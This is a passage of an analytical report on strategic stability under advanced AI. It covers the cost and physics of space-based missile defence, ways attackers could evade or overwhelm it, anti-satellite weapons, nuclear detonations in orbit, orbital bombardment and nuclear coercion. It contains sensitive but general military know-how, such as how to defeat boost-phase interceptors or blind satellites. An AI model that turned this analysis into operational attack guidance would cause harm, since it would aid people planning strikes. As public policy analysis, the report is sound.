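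By May 2026 the official cost estimate for Golden Dome was about $185 billion over ten years. The Space Force had awarded 12 companies contracts worth $3.2 billion for work on orbiting interceptors and aimed to demonstrate a capability by 2028. But in April Michael Guetlein, the general in charge of Golden Dome, had told Congress that these interceptors might not be in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). An interceptor's kill vehicle must also home in on the dim body of an accelerating missile next to a very bright exhaust plume, and the American Physical Society said in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this.

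The Pentagon has not published a full design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, drew up one that would meet the president's order. The CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that this design would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with orbiting interceptors accounting for 60% of the total.

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* describes the CBO's design, which has 7,800 interceptors at $22 million each, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles launched together. That is 390 interceptors in orbit for each one in range, which implies a reach of about 700 km by the formula above. Thin air at altitudes of 300 to 500 km slows the satellites down, so each lasts about five years, and the Pentagon would have to buy some 30,000 over two decades.

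The CBO designed its system to stop a regional power such as North Korea, and says Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. Its $1.2 trillion estimate is higher than the official $185 billion partly because it covers a longer period, but the CBO also suspects that the official plan is smaller or that other budgets will pay for some of it. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for an ambitious version.

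Cheap rockets have already delivered most of the savings they can. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) lists older estimates in which launch made up about 40% of the cost, compared with less than 5% in the CBO's new estimate. Further savings would have to come from the satellites themselves, and Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of designing, testing and assembling these complex machines.

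### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends $10 for every $1 the attacker spends, and the attacker can win by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender spends 10 cents for every $1 the attacker spends.

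The example leaves out how many interceptors the defender must buy for each additional missile. If that number is $n$, and $C_i$ and $C_m$ are the prices of an interceptor and a missile, the ratio is

$$\frac{n\,C_i}{C_m}.$$

The table applies this to several cases. In the third row, the missile releases one warhead and ten decoys that cost almost nothing. The last two rows use the American Physical Society's figure of about $20 million per missile, which is based on the US Minuteman III.

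| Case | Price of interceptor | Interceptors per extra missile | Price of missile | Defender spends per attacker's $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's example today | $10 million | 1 | $1 million | $10 |
| Pimpale's example with AI | $100,000 | 1 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| With AI, four shots at each of 11 objects | $100,000 | 44 | $1 million | $4.40 |
| With AI, two shots from orbit, 1 in 530 in range | $100,000 | 1,060 | $1 million | $106 |
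| CBO's orbiting interceptors | $22 million | 780 | $20 million | $858 |
| CBO's interceptors at a tenth of the price | $2.2 million | 780 | $20 million | $86 |

A hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors is therefore not enough to invert the ratio if the defender must also shoot at decoys or keep hundreds of interceptors in orbit for each one in range. Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, though. A new missile with its silo might cost $200 million, which would reduce the last figure from $86 to about $9. If the missile carried ten warheads, one hit in the boost phase would stop them all.

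A much richer defender can also afford to lose this contest. At the CBO's price, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion, and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost another $440 billion a year. At a tenth of the price, the bill would be $220 billion and then $44 billion a year, which the United States could manage, since it spends around a trillion dollars a year on defence. A threefold saving is easier to justify, and would bring the bill to about $730 billion and then almost $150 billion a year. That would be a huge programme, but one that a government could take on if it expected to disarm its rivals.

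By the CBO's ratio, 100,000 interceptors could intercept about 128 missiles launched together from one area. Russia has more than 500 launchers on land and at sea. Even Pimpale's constellation might therefore fail against an undamaged Russian force. He proposes it mainly to intercept missiles that survive a first strike.

Pimpale assumes that the rival's costs would stay the same while the leader's fell. This is reasonable at first, but a rival that obtained similar AI a year or two later would get cheaper missiles and decoys too, possibly before the leader had finished its constellation. The rival also starts with an arsenal it has already paid for. Russia, for example, could load its reserve warheads onto existing missiles, which would cost far less than building new missiles. The defender also has to replace its satellites every five years, whereas silos last for decades.

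### Ways round a shield

Putting more warheads on each missile would overwhelm midcourse interceptors, but it would not help against interceptors that hit the missile while its engines burn. An attacker can get past those by launching many missiles at once from the same place. The American Physical Society estimates that new interceptors would move into range after about 200 seconds. A defender could treat launches farther apart than that as separate small attacks, but ten missiles launched within a minute would all face the same few interceptors.

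The attacker can also build missiles that burn faster. In the 1980s, American engineers studied designs that would finish burning within about a minute, at an altitude below 100 km. An interceptor orbiting at 300 km or more could not reach such a missile before it burned out, however many interceptors were in orbit. These missiles would be heavier or carry less, and Russia and China would need years to replace the ones they have. Quicker measures include launching decoy rockets alongside the real ones or programming the missiles to swerve.

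Attacking the interceptors could be easier than evading them. An enemy would need to destroy only the 20 or so, out of 7,800, that were about to pass over its silos. It could then launch through the gap before others arrived. The interceptors could fire at incoming weapons, but each one that did so could no longer stop a missile.

A rocket carries hypersonic gliders into space or near-space. They then drop into the upper atmosphere and steer towards their target. They fly too low for most midcourse interceptors and can change course unpredictably. Fearon points out that an attacker could choose the turns at random, just as the crew of a mobile launcher can choose its route at random. But a glider's rocket is as visible as any other while it burns, which leaves it exposed to interceptors in orbit. A warhead on a fractional orbital path could approach from a direction that ground radars do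 not watch, but its rocket would also be exposed to those interceptors.

Russia has developed two weapons that never leave the atmosphere, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik and an autonomous, nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which carries a nuclear warhead. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested Poseidon. Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty, contributed to such projects. At 100 km/h, a torpedo would take about 60 hours to travel 6,000 km, and it could hit only targets near the coast, so it would be useless for a surprise attack on missile silos. It could still deter one, because the attacker would expect to lose a city such as New York three days later. Fearon adds that Russia might leave such torpedoes on the seabed in advance.

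He also suggests that a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Ukraine showed in June 2025 that weapons can be smuggled far into enemy territory, when it attacked Russian airfields with drones it had hidden in trucks. Nuclear devices would be much riskier to hide. If the rival found one, it might treat the smuggling as an act of war, and the owner would have to trust a few agents abroad with a bomb for years. Most governments guard their warheads too closely to accept this willingly, but they might if they had no other way to retaliate.

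Fearon considers an AI that could detect every smuggling attempt and replies only that it "would really be something". Better surveillance could make smuggling harder. But a shield that stops missiles is worth much less if the leader also has to search every container, fishing boat and stretch of seabed, without ever being sure it has found everything.

### What a leaky shield adds after a first strike

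A missile defence that would fail against a full attack could work much better against the few warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose it stops each surviving warhead with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows the average number that would get through, with the chance that none do in brackets. The last row, 180 warheads, is about a tenth of Russia's deployed force.

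| Surviving warheads | Shield stops 50% | Shield stops 90% | Shield stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 (13%) | 0.3 (73%) | 0.03 (97%) |
| 30 | 15 (almost 0%) | 3 (4%) | 0.3 (74%) |
| 180 | 90 (almost 0%) | 18 (almost 0%) | 1.8 (16%) |

If a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 single-warhead missiles, it has only a 5% chance of destroying them all. If a shield then has a 90% chance of stopping each missile that survives, the chance that none lands rises to 74%. Without the shield, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each missile to get the same result. Building a mediocre shield might be easier than improving an already excellent strike that much. This is the best argument for Pimpale's view that missile defence matters so much.

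The attacker would also know when the war was going to start, so it could move its ships into position beforehand and let the orbiting interceptors fire without waiting for a decision. The rival's surviving crews might have lost contact with their leaders and each other, and would probably launch only a few missiles at a time. The American Physical Society notes that the ground- and ship-based interceptors the United States planned to have would greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. Most of those interceptors would still have to deal with decoys, but China has to take the interceptors into account when it decides how many missiles to build.

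Submarines would again be the hardest problem. In August 1991 a Soviet submarine launched all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes. A single submarine that escaped the first strike could therefore launch more missiles at once than the CBO's 7,800 interceptors could handle, and from an unexpected place. If each missile carried four warheads, a defence that stopped 90% of the 16 missiles would still let through about six warheads on average.

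The percentages assumed in the table would also be hard to measure beforehand, because the attacker would not see the enemy's real decoys in large numbers until the surviving warheads were already in flight.

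## Weapons in orbit and weapons against satellites

An attacker planning a disarming strike and a defender planning to launch on warning would both depend on satellites, so each has reasons to attack the other's. Some governments have also studied weapons that would hit the ground from orbit. The table sorts both kinds of weapon by where they are based and what they hit.

| Path | Tested or fielded | Alleged by governments | Only proposed |
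|---|---|---|---|
| Ground to space | Anti-satellite missiles, jammers, lasers that blind cameras | More powerful Chinese lasers that could threaten higher orbits | High-power microwave weapons |
| Space to space | Soviet interceptor satellites, satellites that approach others | A Russian satellite with a nuclear warhead, Chinese lasers in orbit | Orbital mines |
| Space to ground | Soviet fractional orbital bombardment | A Chinese version of it | Kinetic rods, lasers aimed at the ground |

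Interceptors in orbit belong partly in the second row, because a weapon that can hit a missile in space could usually hit a satellite too.

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that have or are developing ways to attack satellites. In war, states have used only methods that don't destroy the satellite, such as jamming. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). American capabilities are probably larger than the public record suggests. At a discussion published as CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the foundation's Victoria Samson said that much of the public data on satellite movements comes from the US government and American tracking companies. The companies willingly discuss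 Russian and Chinese satellites but not American ones.

### Anti-satellite missiles

An anti-satellite missile climbs into the satellite's path. It does not need to reach orbital speed, because the satellite's own speed of more than 7 km per second does most of the damage. Samson dates the first anti-satellite tests to 1959 for the United States, 1963 for the Soviet Union, 2007 for China and 2019 for India. The first American missile passed several kilometres from its target. Five later missiles destroyed satellites belonging to the countries that fired them.

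| Year | Country | Altitude | Trackable pieces of debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States | 555 km | about 285 |
| 2007 | China | 865 km | more than 3,000 |
| 2008 | United States | 250 km | about 175 |
| 2019 | India | 300 km | about 130 |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | more than 1,500 |

Debris at an altitude of 250 km falls within months because thin air slows it, but pieces at 865 km can stay up for decades. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all anti-satellite tests, including Soviet ones, and 2,773 of those pieces are still in orbit. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

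Missiles work best against a few valuable satellites. The Lieber Institute's *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon* compares using them against a large network to using a flyswatter against a swarm. Destroying a tenth of Starlink's 10,000 satellites would take 1,000 missiles, even if none missed. SpaceX launched about 3,000 satellites in 2025, so it could replace the losses in four months. Early-warning satellites are far fewer, but many orbit at about 36,000 km, which a missile would take hours to reach.

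### Jamming and lasers

A jammer drowns out a satellite's signal, and a spoofer sends a false one. Both have a large advantage over the satellite because they can be much closer to the receiver. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a one-watt jammer 10 km away is as strong at the receiver as a four-megawatt transmitter at a GPS satellite's altitude of 20,000 km. In January 2026 Iran spoofed the GPS signals that Starlink terminals use to work out where they are, and Iranian users lost service until a fix arrived soon afterwards.

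An attacker can also target the computers on the ground. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, and Western governments blamed Russia. An analysis discussed at CSIS counted 161 space-related cyber operations in that war between 2022 and 2025.

Lasers can dazzle a satellite's camera for as long as the beam is on it, or damage the sensor permanently. Russia has a truck-mounted laser called Peresvet. In 2019 the chief of its general staff said the army had deployed it with five divisions of mobile missiles, to cover their movements. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) says China already has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. The agency also thinks China could put such weapons in orbit by the end of the decade (The Vanguard USA, *DIA says China could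 field orbital directed-energy weapons*, 2026), but nobody has publicly shown that China has tested one in space.

The United States is developing similar weapons. The Space Force tested a new ground-based jammer, the Remote Modular Terminal, in 2024, and it now states that it aims to operate weapons in orbit.

### Satellites that follow other satellites

The Soviet Union fielded the first satellite built to destroy others, the Istrebitel Sputnik ("satellite destroyer"). According to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026), a history of Soviet and Russian space weapons, it flew close to its target, homed in with its own radar and blew itself up. It was in service from 1978 to 1993.

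Modern satellites approach each other for many reasons, including inspection, eavesdropping and repair, so a close approach alone does not reveal a weapon. Clayton Swope of CSIS pays more attention to whether two satellites share an orbital plane, the flat sheet in space that contains the whole orbit. Turning an orbit through an angle $\theta$ requires a change in speed of

$$\Delta v = 2v\sin(\theta/2),$$

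where $v$ is the satellite's speed. At 7.6 km per second, a turn of 10° takes 1.3 km per second, more than most satellites can manage in their lifetime. A satellite already in the same plane as its target can reach it with little fuel.

In April 2026 Russia launched five satellites, and by late May four of them had moved into the same orbital plane as a satellite of the Finnish company ICEYE, which provides radar images to Ukraine. Swope found it hard to see this as anything but a threat. An image in The Jerusalem Post's *Russia plans to launch nuclear-armed satellite within year, German media say* shows that one of the five, Cosmos 2612, later came very close to an ICEYE satellite. This does not establish that Cosmos 2612 is armed. The evidence is stronger for Cosmos 2543, which, according to the Arms Control Association, manoeuvred near an American spy satellite in January 2020 and fired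 a high-speed projectile into space that July.

Ordinary servicing satellites could do similar harm. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way, and in 2025 it appears to have refuelled from another satellite. A spacecraft that can move a dead satellite could probably move a working one. CEPA's *Rogue Russia Menaces Humanity’s Future in Outer Space* treats this overlap between servicing and attack as a central problem for arms control.

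### What a nuclear explosion does in orbit

On 9 July 1962 the United States launched a 1.4-megaton warhead from Johnston Island in the Pacific and exploded it at an altitude of 400 km. The test, Starfish Prime, affected at least six of the roughly 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the Lieber Institute. It also knocked out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away.

Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so most of the bomb's energy escapes as X-rays. These can wreck nearby satellites immediately, but they weaken with the square of distance, and the Earth blocks them. Only about one in seven satellites at 500 km would be in view of an explosion at that altitude. Gamma rays from the bomb also hit the upper atmosphere and knock electrons loose, which creates the pulse of radio energy that caused the damage in Hawaii.

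Most of the harm to satellites comes later, from fast electrons released by the bomb's radioactive debris. The Earth's magnetic field traps these electrons in a belt around the planet. Satellites pass through the belt on every orbit, and the radiation gradually ruins their electronics and solar panels. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after Starfish Prime, failed within months.

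Modern satellite networks might fare worse. A modelling study released on 6 November 2026 found that a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic could disable about 98% of the low-orbit network it examined within a week, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *Один вибух проти тисяч супутників* (2026). The result depends on the bomb's power, its location and the satellites' resistance to radiation. Starfish Prime disabled satellites more slowly, though many of today's commercial satellites use cheaper and less protected electronics than military ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the American congressman Mike Turner has warned that such a weapon could make low orbit unusable for up to a year.

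### Cosmos 2553 and the alleged Russian weapon

Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 in February 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. The satellite orbits at about 2,000 km, an unusual altitude inside the inner Van Allen belt, a natural zone of trapped radiation. Russia says the satellite is testing how electronics cope with radiation. According to the German research institute SWP (2025), the US government rejects this explanation because it thinks the radiation there is too weak for the endurance tests Russia described.

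American officials say Cosmos 2553 is a test platform for a future nuclear anti-satellite weapon, not a weapon itself. In late 2024, radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs showed the satellite tumbling, which suggests it no longer works, according to NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025).

In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia said the text should have banned all weapons in space. That objection is consistent with its long-standing diplomacy, but Russia could have supported the resolution and still sought a wider ban.

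The allegation became more specific in November 2026, when three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. They said the satellite had been in storage near Moscow for several years. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the report propaganda (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space*, 2026), and the Kremlin also dismissed it (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*, 2026). No independent source had confirmed that Sputnik-S had a warhead.

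The orbit of Cosmos 2553 is public and companies can track it, but outsiders cannot check the American intelligence behind the claim that Russia has a nuclear programme in space. The DIA did repeat the claim in its 2026 assessment, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). The forecast of an imminent launch has even weaker support because it came from unnamed officials.

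Russia has a plausible motive for setting off a nuclear weapon in low orbit. Stein reviewed articles in the Russian military journal *Military Thought* and found writers who worry about orbiting interceptors and consider Starlink a legitimate target. But the explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, so Russia would have to care more about clearing low orbit than about keeping its own satellites there.

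### Fractional orbital bombardment

A fractional orbital weapon puts a warhead into low orbit and then fires a braking rocket to bring it down before it completes a circuit. The Soviet Union declared such a system operational in 1968 and dismantled it in 1983. Its warheads could fly south over Antarctica and approach the United States from the side its radars did not cover.

Even on the usual northern route, a low orbit shortens radar warning. A radar can detect an object at altitude $h$ from about $\sqrt{2R_Eh}$ away, where $R_E$ is the Earth's radius. For a warhead at 150 km, that distance is about 1,400 km, or three minutes of flight. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs above 1,000 km, so radars can detect it roughly 15 minutes before it lands.

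But the southern route is about 30,000 km long and takes more than an hour. American satellites have detected the heat of missile launches since the early 1970s, so a leader who trusted the satellites would get more warning of a southern attack than of an ordinary one. The attacker might disguise the launch as a civilian one, though that would be difficult with hundreds of rockets. Fractional bombardment is therefore more useful for getting retaliation past a missile defence than for a surprise attack on a rival's silos. Stein says the Soviet system was also too inaccurate to threaten American nuclear forces, which is one reason Washington tolerated it.

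Better guidance may change that. American officials say that in July 2021 China sent a hypersonic glider most of the way around the world before it came down in China. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. In May 2026 Russia announced a successful test of its Sarmat missile, which it says can fly over the South Pole to reach its targets.

### Kinetic rods and orbital lasers

A kinetic rod is a heavy metal bar that would fall from orbit and do damage through its speed alone. American military planners have discussed the idea for decades, but no state is known to have built one. The usual design is a tungsten rod about 6 metres long and 30 cm thick, with a mass of 8.3 tonnes. If it hits the ground at 3 km per second, its energy is

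$$\tfrac12 mv^2 = \tfrac12 \times 8300 \times 3000^2 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{10}\ \text{joules},$$

or about 9 tonnes of TNT. At that speed, any object has only slightly more energy than its own weight in TNT. A 100-kiloton warhead releases about 11,000 times as much as the rod, and even the least powerful American nuclear weapon releases more than 30 times as much.

The rod would be better at penetrating its target. A very fast rod of length $L$ penetrates to a depth of roughly $L\sqrt{\rho_r/\rho_t}$, where $\rho_r$ and $\rho_t$ are the densities of the rod and the target. For a tungsten rod hitting concrete, this depth is about 17 metres. That is enough to destroy a silo without fallout, but only with a direct hit.

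The rods also have to be in the right place. If a rod can hit anything within 500 km of its path, it can reach about 12.6 million square kilometres in half an hour, a fortieth of the Earth's surface. A state that wanted to be able to start an attack within half an hour at any time would therefore need about 40 rods in orbit for each target. For 300 silos, it would need 12,000 rods. Even without braking rockets, these would weigh 100,000 tonnes and take about 6,000 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. An attacker that could choose when to attack might bunch the rods so that they passed over the silos together. It might then need only one rod per silo and 150 launches, but its rival could see the bunch approaching.

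| Weapon | Time from order to impact | Weapons needed per target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intercontinental missile | about 30 minutes | 1 | Radars see it early |
| Fractional orbital weapon | about 25 minutes, or over an hour by the southern route | 1 | Carries less than the same rocket on a normal path |
| Weapon waiting in orbit | up to 30 minutes' wait, then 10 to 45 minutes to descend | about 40, fewer with planning | The owner must launch and replace them all |

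These counts assume that every weapon works. A nuclear warhead waiting in orbit would have the same coverage problem as a rod, and its owner would have to trust it to stay safe and respond correctly to commands for years without maintenance.

An orbiting laser would deliver little energy to targets on the ground, and clouds would stop it. A ten-megawatt laser firing for 100 seconds would deliver about as much energy as a quarter of a tonne of TNT. That could destroy an aircraft or a satellite but would barely mark a silo. The Soviet Union tried to put Polyus, a test platform for a laser weapon, into orbit in May 1987. It turned too far after separating from its rocket, fired its engine in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

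### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or otherwise station them in space. It also forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit, such as rods, lasers and interceptors, or nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The treaty never defines weapons of mass destruction, as *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight* points out, but few people would count a rod with the energy of 9 tonnes of TNT as one.

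The Soviet fractional system exposed a gap in the treaty's wording. The United States accepted the argument that a warhead which came down before completing an orbit had not been placed "in orbit". That argument would not cover Sputnik-S if it carried a warhead, but the treaty gives other countries no right to inspect a satellite before launch. A state can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

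A separate 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. Russia and the United States are parties to it, but China and North Korea are not.

### Which side needs its satellites more

A disarming strike depends on satellites for longer than a defence does. If radar satellites lose track of a mobile launcher for even ten minutes, the attacker can no longer be sure of hitting it with one warhead. The defender could therefore protect its launchers by jamming the satellites' radars at the right time instead of destroying the satellites. The jammers could travel with the launchers, although the attacker might then aim at the jammers. Even if the attacker also lost GPS, its missiles could still hit silos because they carry their own guidance.

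The defender needs its early-warning satellites for only a few minutes, but those minutes matter if it plans to launch on warning. An attacker could place its own satellites nearby in advance. The DIA reports that a Chinese satellite, TJS-3, came within 10 km of other countries' satellites several times in 2023. From that distance, a satellite closing at 100 metres per second could reach its target in 100 seconds. Ground radars would still provide some warning, and the sudden loss of several satellites would be a strong sign of an attack. Losing the satellites would matter less to a defender that planned to retaliate only after the first explosions.

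A nuclear weapon in orbit is poorly suited to stopping a first strike already under way. The strike would take about half an hour, but the explosion would take days or weeks to damage satellites that weren't close to it. Russia would therefore have to use the weapon before the attack, perhaps in a crisis when it saw a rival's interceptors filling low orbit. The explosion would damage mostly the surveillance satellites and interceptors there, and many early-warning satellites in higher orbits would keep working. Threatening to use the weapon might discourage a rival from depending on low orbit at all.

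Vulnerable satellites create the same pressure to strike first as vulnerable missiles. Stein says Soviet and Russian planners have seen destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. He adds that the end of New START removed limits on interfering with the satellites that monitor nuclear forces. An attack on a radar satellite during a conventional war might therefore look like preparation for a nuclear one, even if it was meant to protect ground troops.

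### Could one state control orbit?

To control orbit, a state would have to disable its rivals' satellites, stop them from launching more and protect its own. The United States has not fully managed this even against Iran. In 2026 American officers claimed "space superiority" over Iran, which has about 14 satellites. Samson disagreed at CSIS because Iran could still get satellite images from Russia and China.

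China would be much harder. It had more than 510 surveillance satellites in July 2026, according to the DIA. If the leader destroyed 500 of them with missiles and each broke into 1,000 trackable pieces, the debris would total half a million pieces, more than 70 times as many as all tests so far have produced. The leader would probably have the most satellites to lose, so it would prefer jamming, lasers and above all hacking, which might disable a whole fleet quickly without creating debris.

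Superintelligence could help most with hacking satellites, because hacking requires no new rockets. Some satellites are poorly protected. The Secure World Foundation describes communications satellites that do not encrypt their data, as well as major breaches of the European Space Agency's computers. Military satellites are probably harder targets, and their owners could regain control of some that were hacked. AI could also fly satellites in combat, where decisions may be needed before signals can arrive from the ground. Russian military writers already expect fighting spacecraft to be highly automated.

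Stopping a rival's satellite launches might take surprisingly few orbiting interceptors. A rocket carrying a satellite burns for about eight or nine minutes, much longer than a missile, so an interceptor has more time to reach it. Under the American Physical Society's assumptions about speed and detection, a little over 100 perfectly reliable interceptors could stop one rocket at a time. But the rival could launch several rockets together, and would probably consider the first interception an act of war.

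A network large enough to fight for control of orbit and also stop missiles would need far more launches. If each interceptor and its carrier satellite together weighed a tonne, the Congressional Budget Office's 7,800 interceptors would take about 460 Falcon 9 launches, or less than three years at SpaceX's 2025 rate of about 165 launches a year. Pimpale's 100,000 would take almost 36 years at that rate. Launching them on SpaceX's larger Starship, which is designed to carry about 100 tonnes, would take 1,000 flights, plus 200 a year for replacements.

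Even without superintelligence, the United States already has a large lead over China in satellite launches. China put 384 satellites into orbit in 2025, about an eighth of the number SpaceX launched for Starlink alone. But a rival that is behind in launches could still ruin low orbit for everyone.

A weaker state would not need a satellite to do that. A missile with a range of 1,000 km can reach an altitude of about 500 km if it flies straight up. North Korea has many such missiles, as well as nuclear warheads. A short-range missile also burns out within about two minutes, often below the altitude where orbiting interceptors can work. The leader could try to hit the warheads as they coasted upwards, but it would face the usual problem with decoys and would have to hit every warhead.

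North Korea would also lose little, since it has few satellites. Exploding a warhead in space would kill almost nobody directly, so the threat might be easier to believe than a threat to destroy Los Angeles. But the explosion would still be a nuclear attack, and the leading country might respond with a nuclear attack of its own.

The leader could build satellites that resist radiation, keep spares on the ground or use higher orbits. Military satellites already have some radiation protection, and a superintelligence might make it lighter and cheaper. But shielding adds mass to every satellite, and a network of 100,000 interceptors is affordable only if each one is light and cheap. Spares would be of limited use until the radiation faded, unless they were protected too.

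## Dominance that leaves the rival's nuclear weapons intact

A leader in superintelligence might still dominate its rivals even if it could neither disarm them nor stop their missiles. A nuclear threat is hard to believe unless the state making it would rather risk its own destruction than give up what is at stake. Russia might start a nuclear war to save Moscow, but nobody expects it to start one over fishing rights. The leader could therefore leave its rivals' weapons alone and take whatever they would not fight a nuclear war to keep. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this kind of power subnuclear dominance.

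People disagree about how far a superintelligent state's dominance would reach. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, whereas the weaker side could live with most earlier military imbalances. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check even on technologically powerful states.

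### Fearon's auction in risk

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between two states with secure second strikes to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons. A state that has lost every battle can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on who cares more as on who is stronger.

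A simple model shows how this works. If winning is worth $v$ to a state and a nuclear war would cost it $D$, the highest risk of nuclear war it should accept is

$$r = \frac{v}{D}.$$

Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for North Korea and 100 for the United States. The North Korean regime values its survival at 60, and the United States values removing the regime at 3. Each side would accept a risk of war up to its stake divided by its loss, which is 60% for North Korea and 3% for the United States, so the United States gives up first. The numbers are invented, but Fearon's point is that the size of each army and economy does not appear in the formula. He thinks North Korea's arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion even without a powerful ally.

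AI could change the result by changing $D$. If a leaky missile defence cut the expected American losses from 100 to 10, the United States would accept a risk of up to 30%. The regime would still accept more risk than that to survive, but it would now lose a contest over something worth only 20 to it. Defences far too weak to support a disarming strike could therefore give the leader more power to coerce. However, neither side would know how much risk the other would accept, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own willingness.

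### Nuclear states that came under attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, although many governments believed it had nuclear weapons. They struck in Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Egypt's army planned to advance only a short way beyond the Suez Canal. By one account, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed on the second day of the war to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

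In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India lost more than 500 soldiers driving them out but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

Ukraine has struck refineries, airfields and early-warning radars inside Russia. In August 2024 its troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for more than seven months. In June 2025, drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia hit bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. Russia responded to these attacks with conventional weapons.

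India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 hit an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's army announced a meeting of the body that controls the weapons, and the defence minister then denied that it had met. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on their owner, but all these attackers had limited aims, and every victim could fight back with conventional weapons. A state facing a superintelligent rival might have no effective conventional response and be left with only nuclear threats. The cases show that a leading state could take something from a nuclear state, but they are weak evidence of what a nuclear state would tolerate if it had no other effective way to respond. The war in Ukraine also supports Fearon in one respect, because fear of nuclear escalation helped keep NATO troops out.

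### What governments say would make them use nuclear weapons

Some governments have described non-nuclear attacks that could lead them to use nuclear weapons. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a 2022 statement in which North Korea promised an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangered the command system for its nuclear forces.

| State | Non-nuclear actions that could lead to nuclear use |
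|---|---|
| Russia (2024) | Conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory; action against sites it needs for nuclear retaliation |
| United States (2018) | Major attacks on its people or infrastructure, or on its nuclear forces, warning systems or command network |
| Pakistan (a senior general, 2002) | Loss of much of its territory, army or air force; economic strangulation; large-scale internal subversion |
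| North Korea (2022) | Attack that endangers command of its nuclear forces |
| China | None, because it says it will never use nuclear weapons first |

Pakistan's list includes economic pressure and political manipulation, two of the routes that a leader might expect to stay below the nuclear threshold. But these statements are partly bluff. Ukrainian troops were inside Russia when President Putin approved the 2024 policy, and he did not carry it out. Karl Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on threats. He adds that an opponent knows how close it can safely go to an exact red line, but might stay farther away from a vague one.

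### Drones and conventional forces

Fearon expects AGI to make armed forces better at taking land from states without nuclear weapons, and sometimes at taking marginal territory from states that have them. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. But he thinks AGI will favour the defender once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. This defensive advantage would not help a rival without AGI against a leader that had it.

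*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with 18 people, mostly current or former senior American officials and heads of national laboratories. Some warned that AI could make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that lost only machines might start wars it would otherwise avoid. Others stressed that AI is hard to adopt. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

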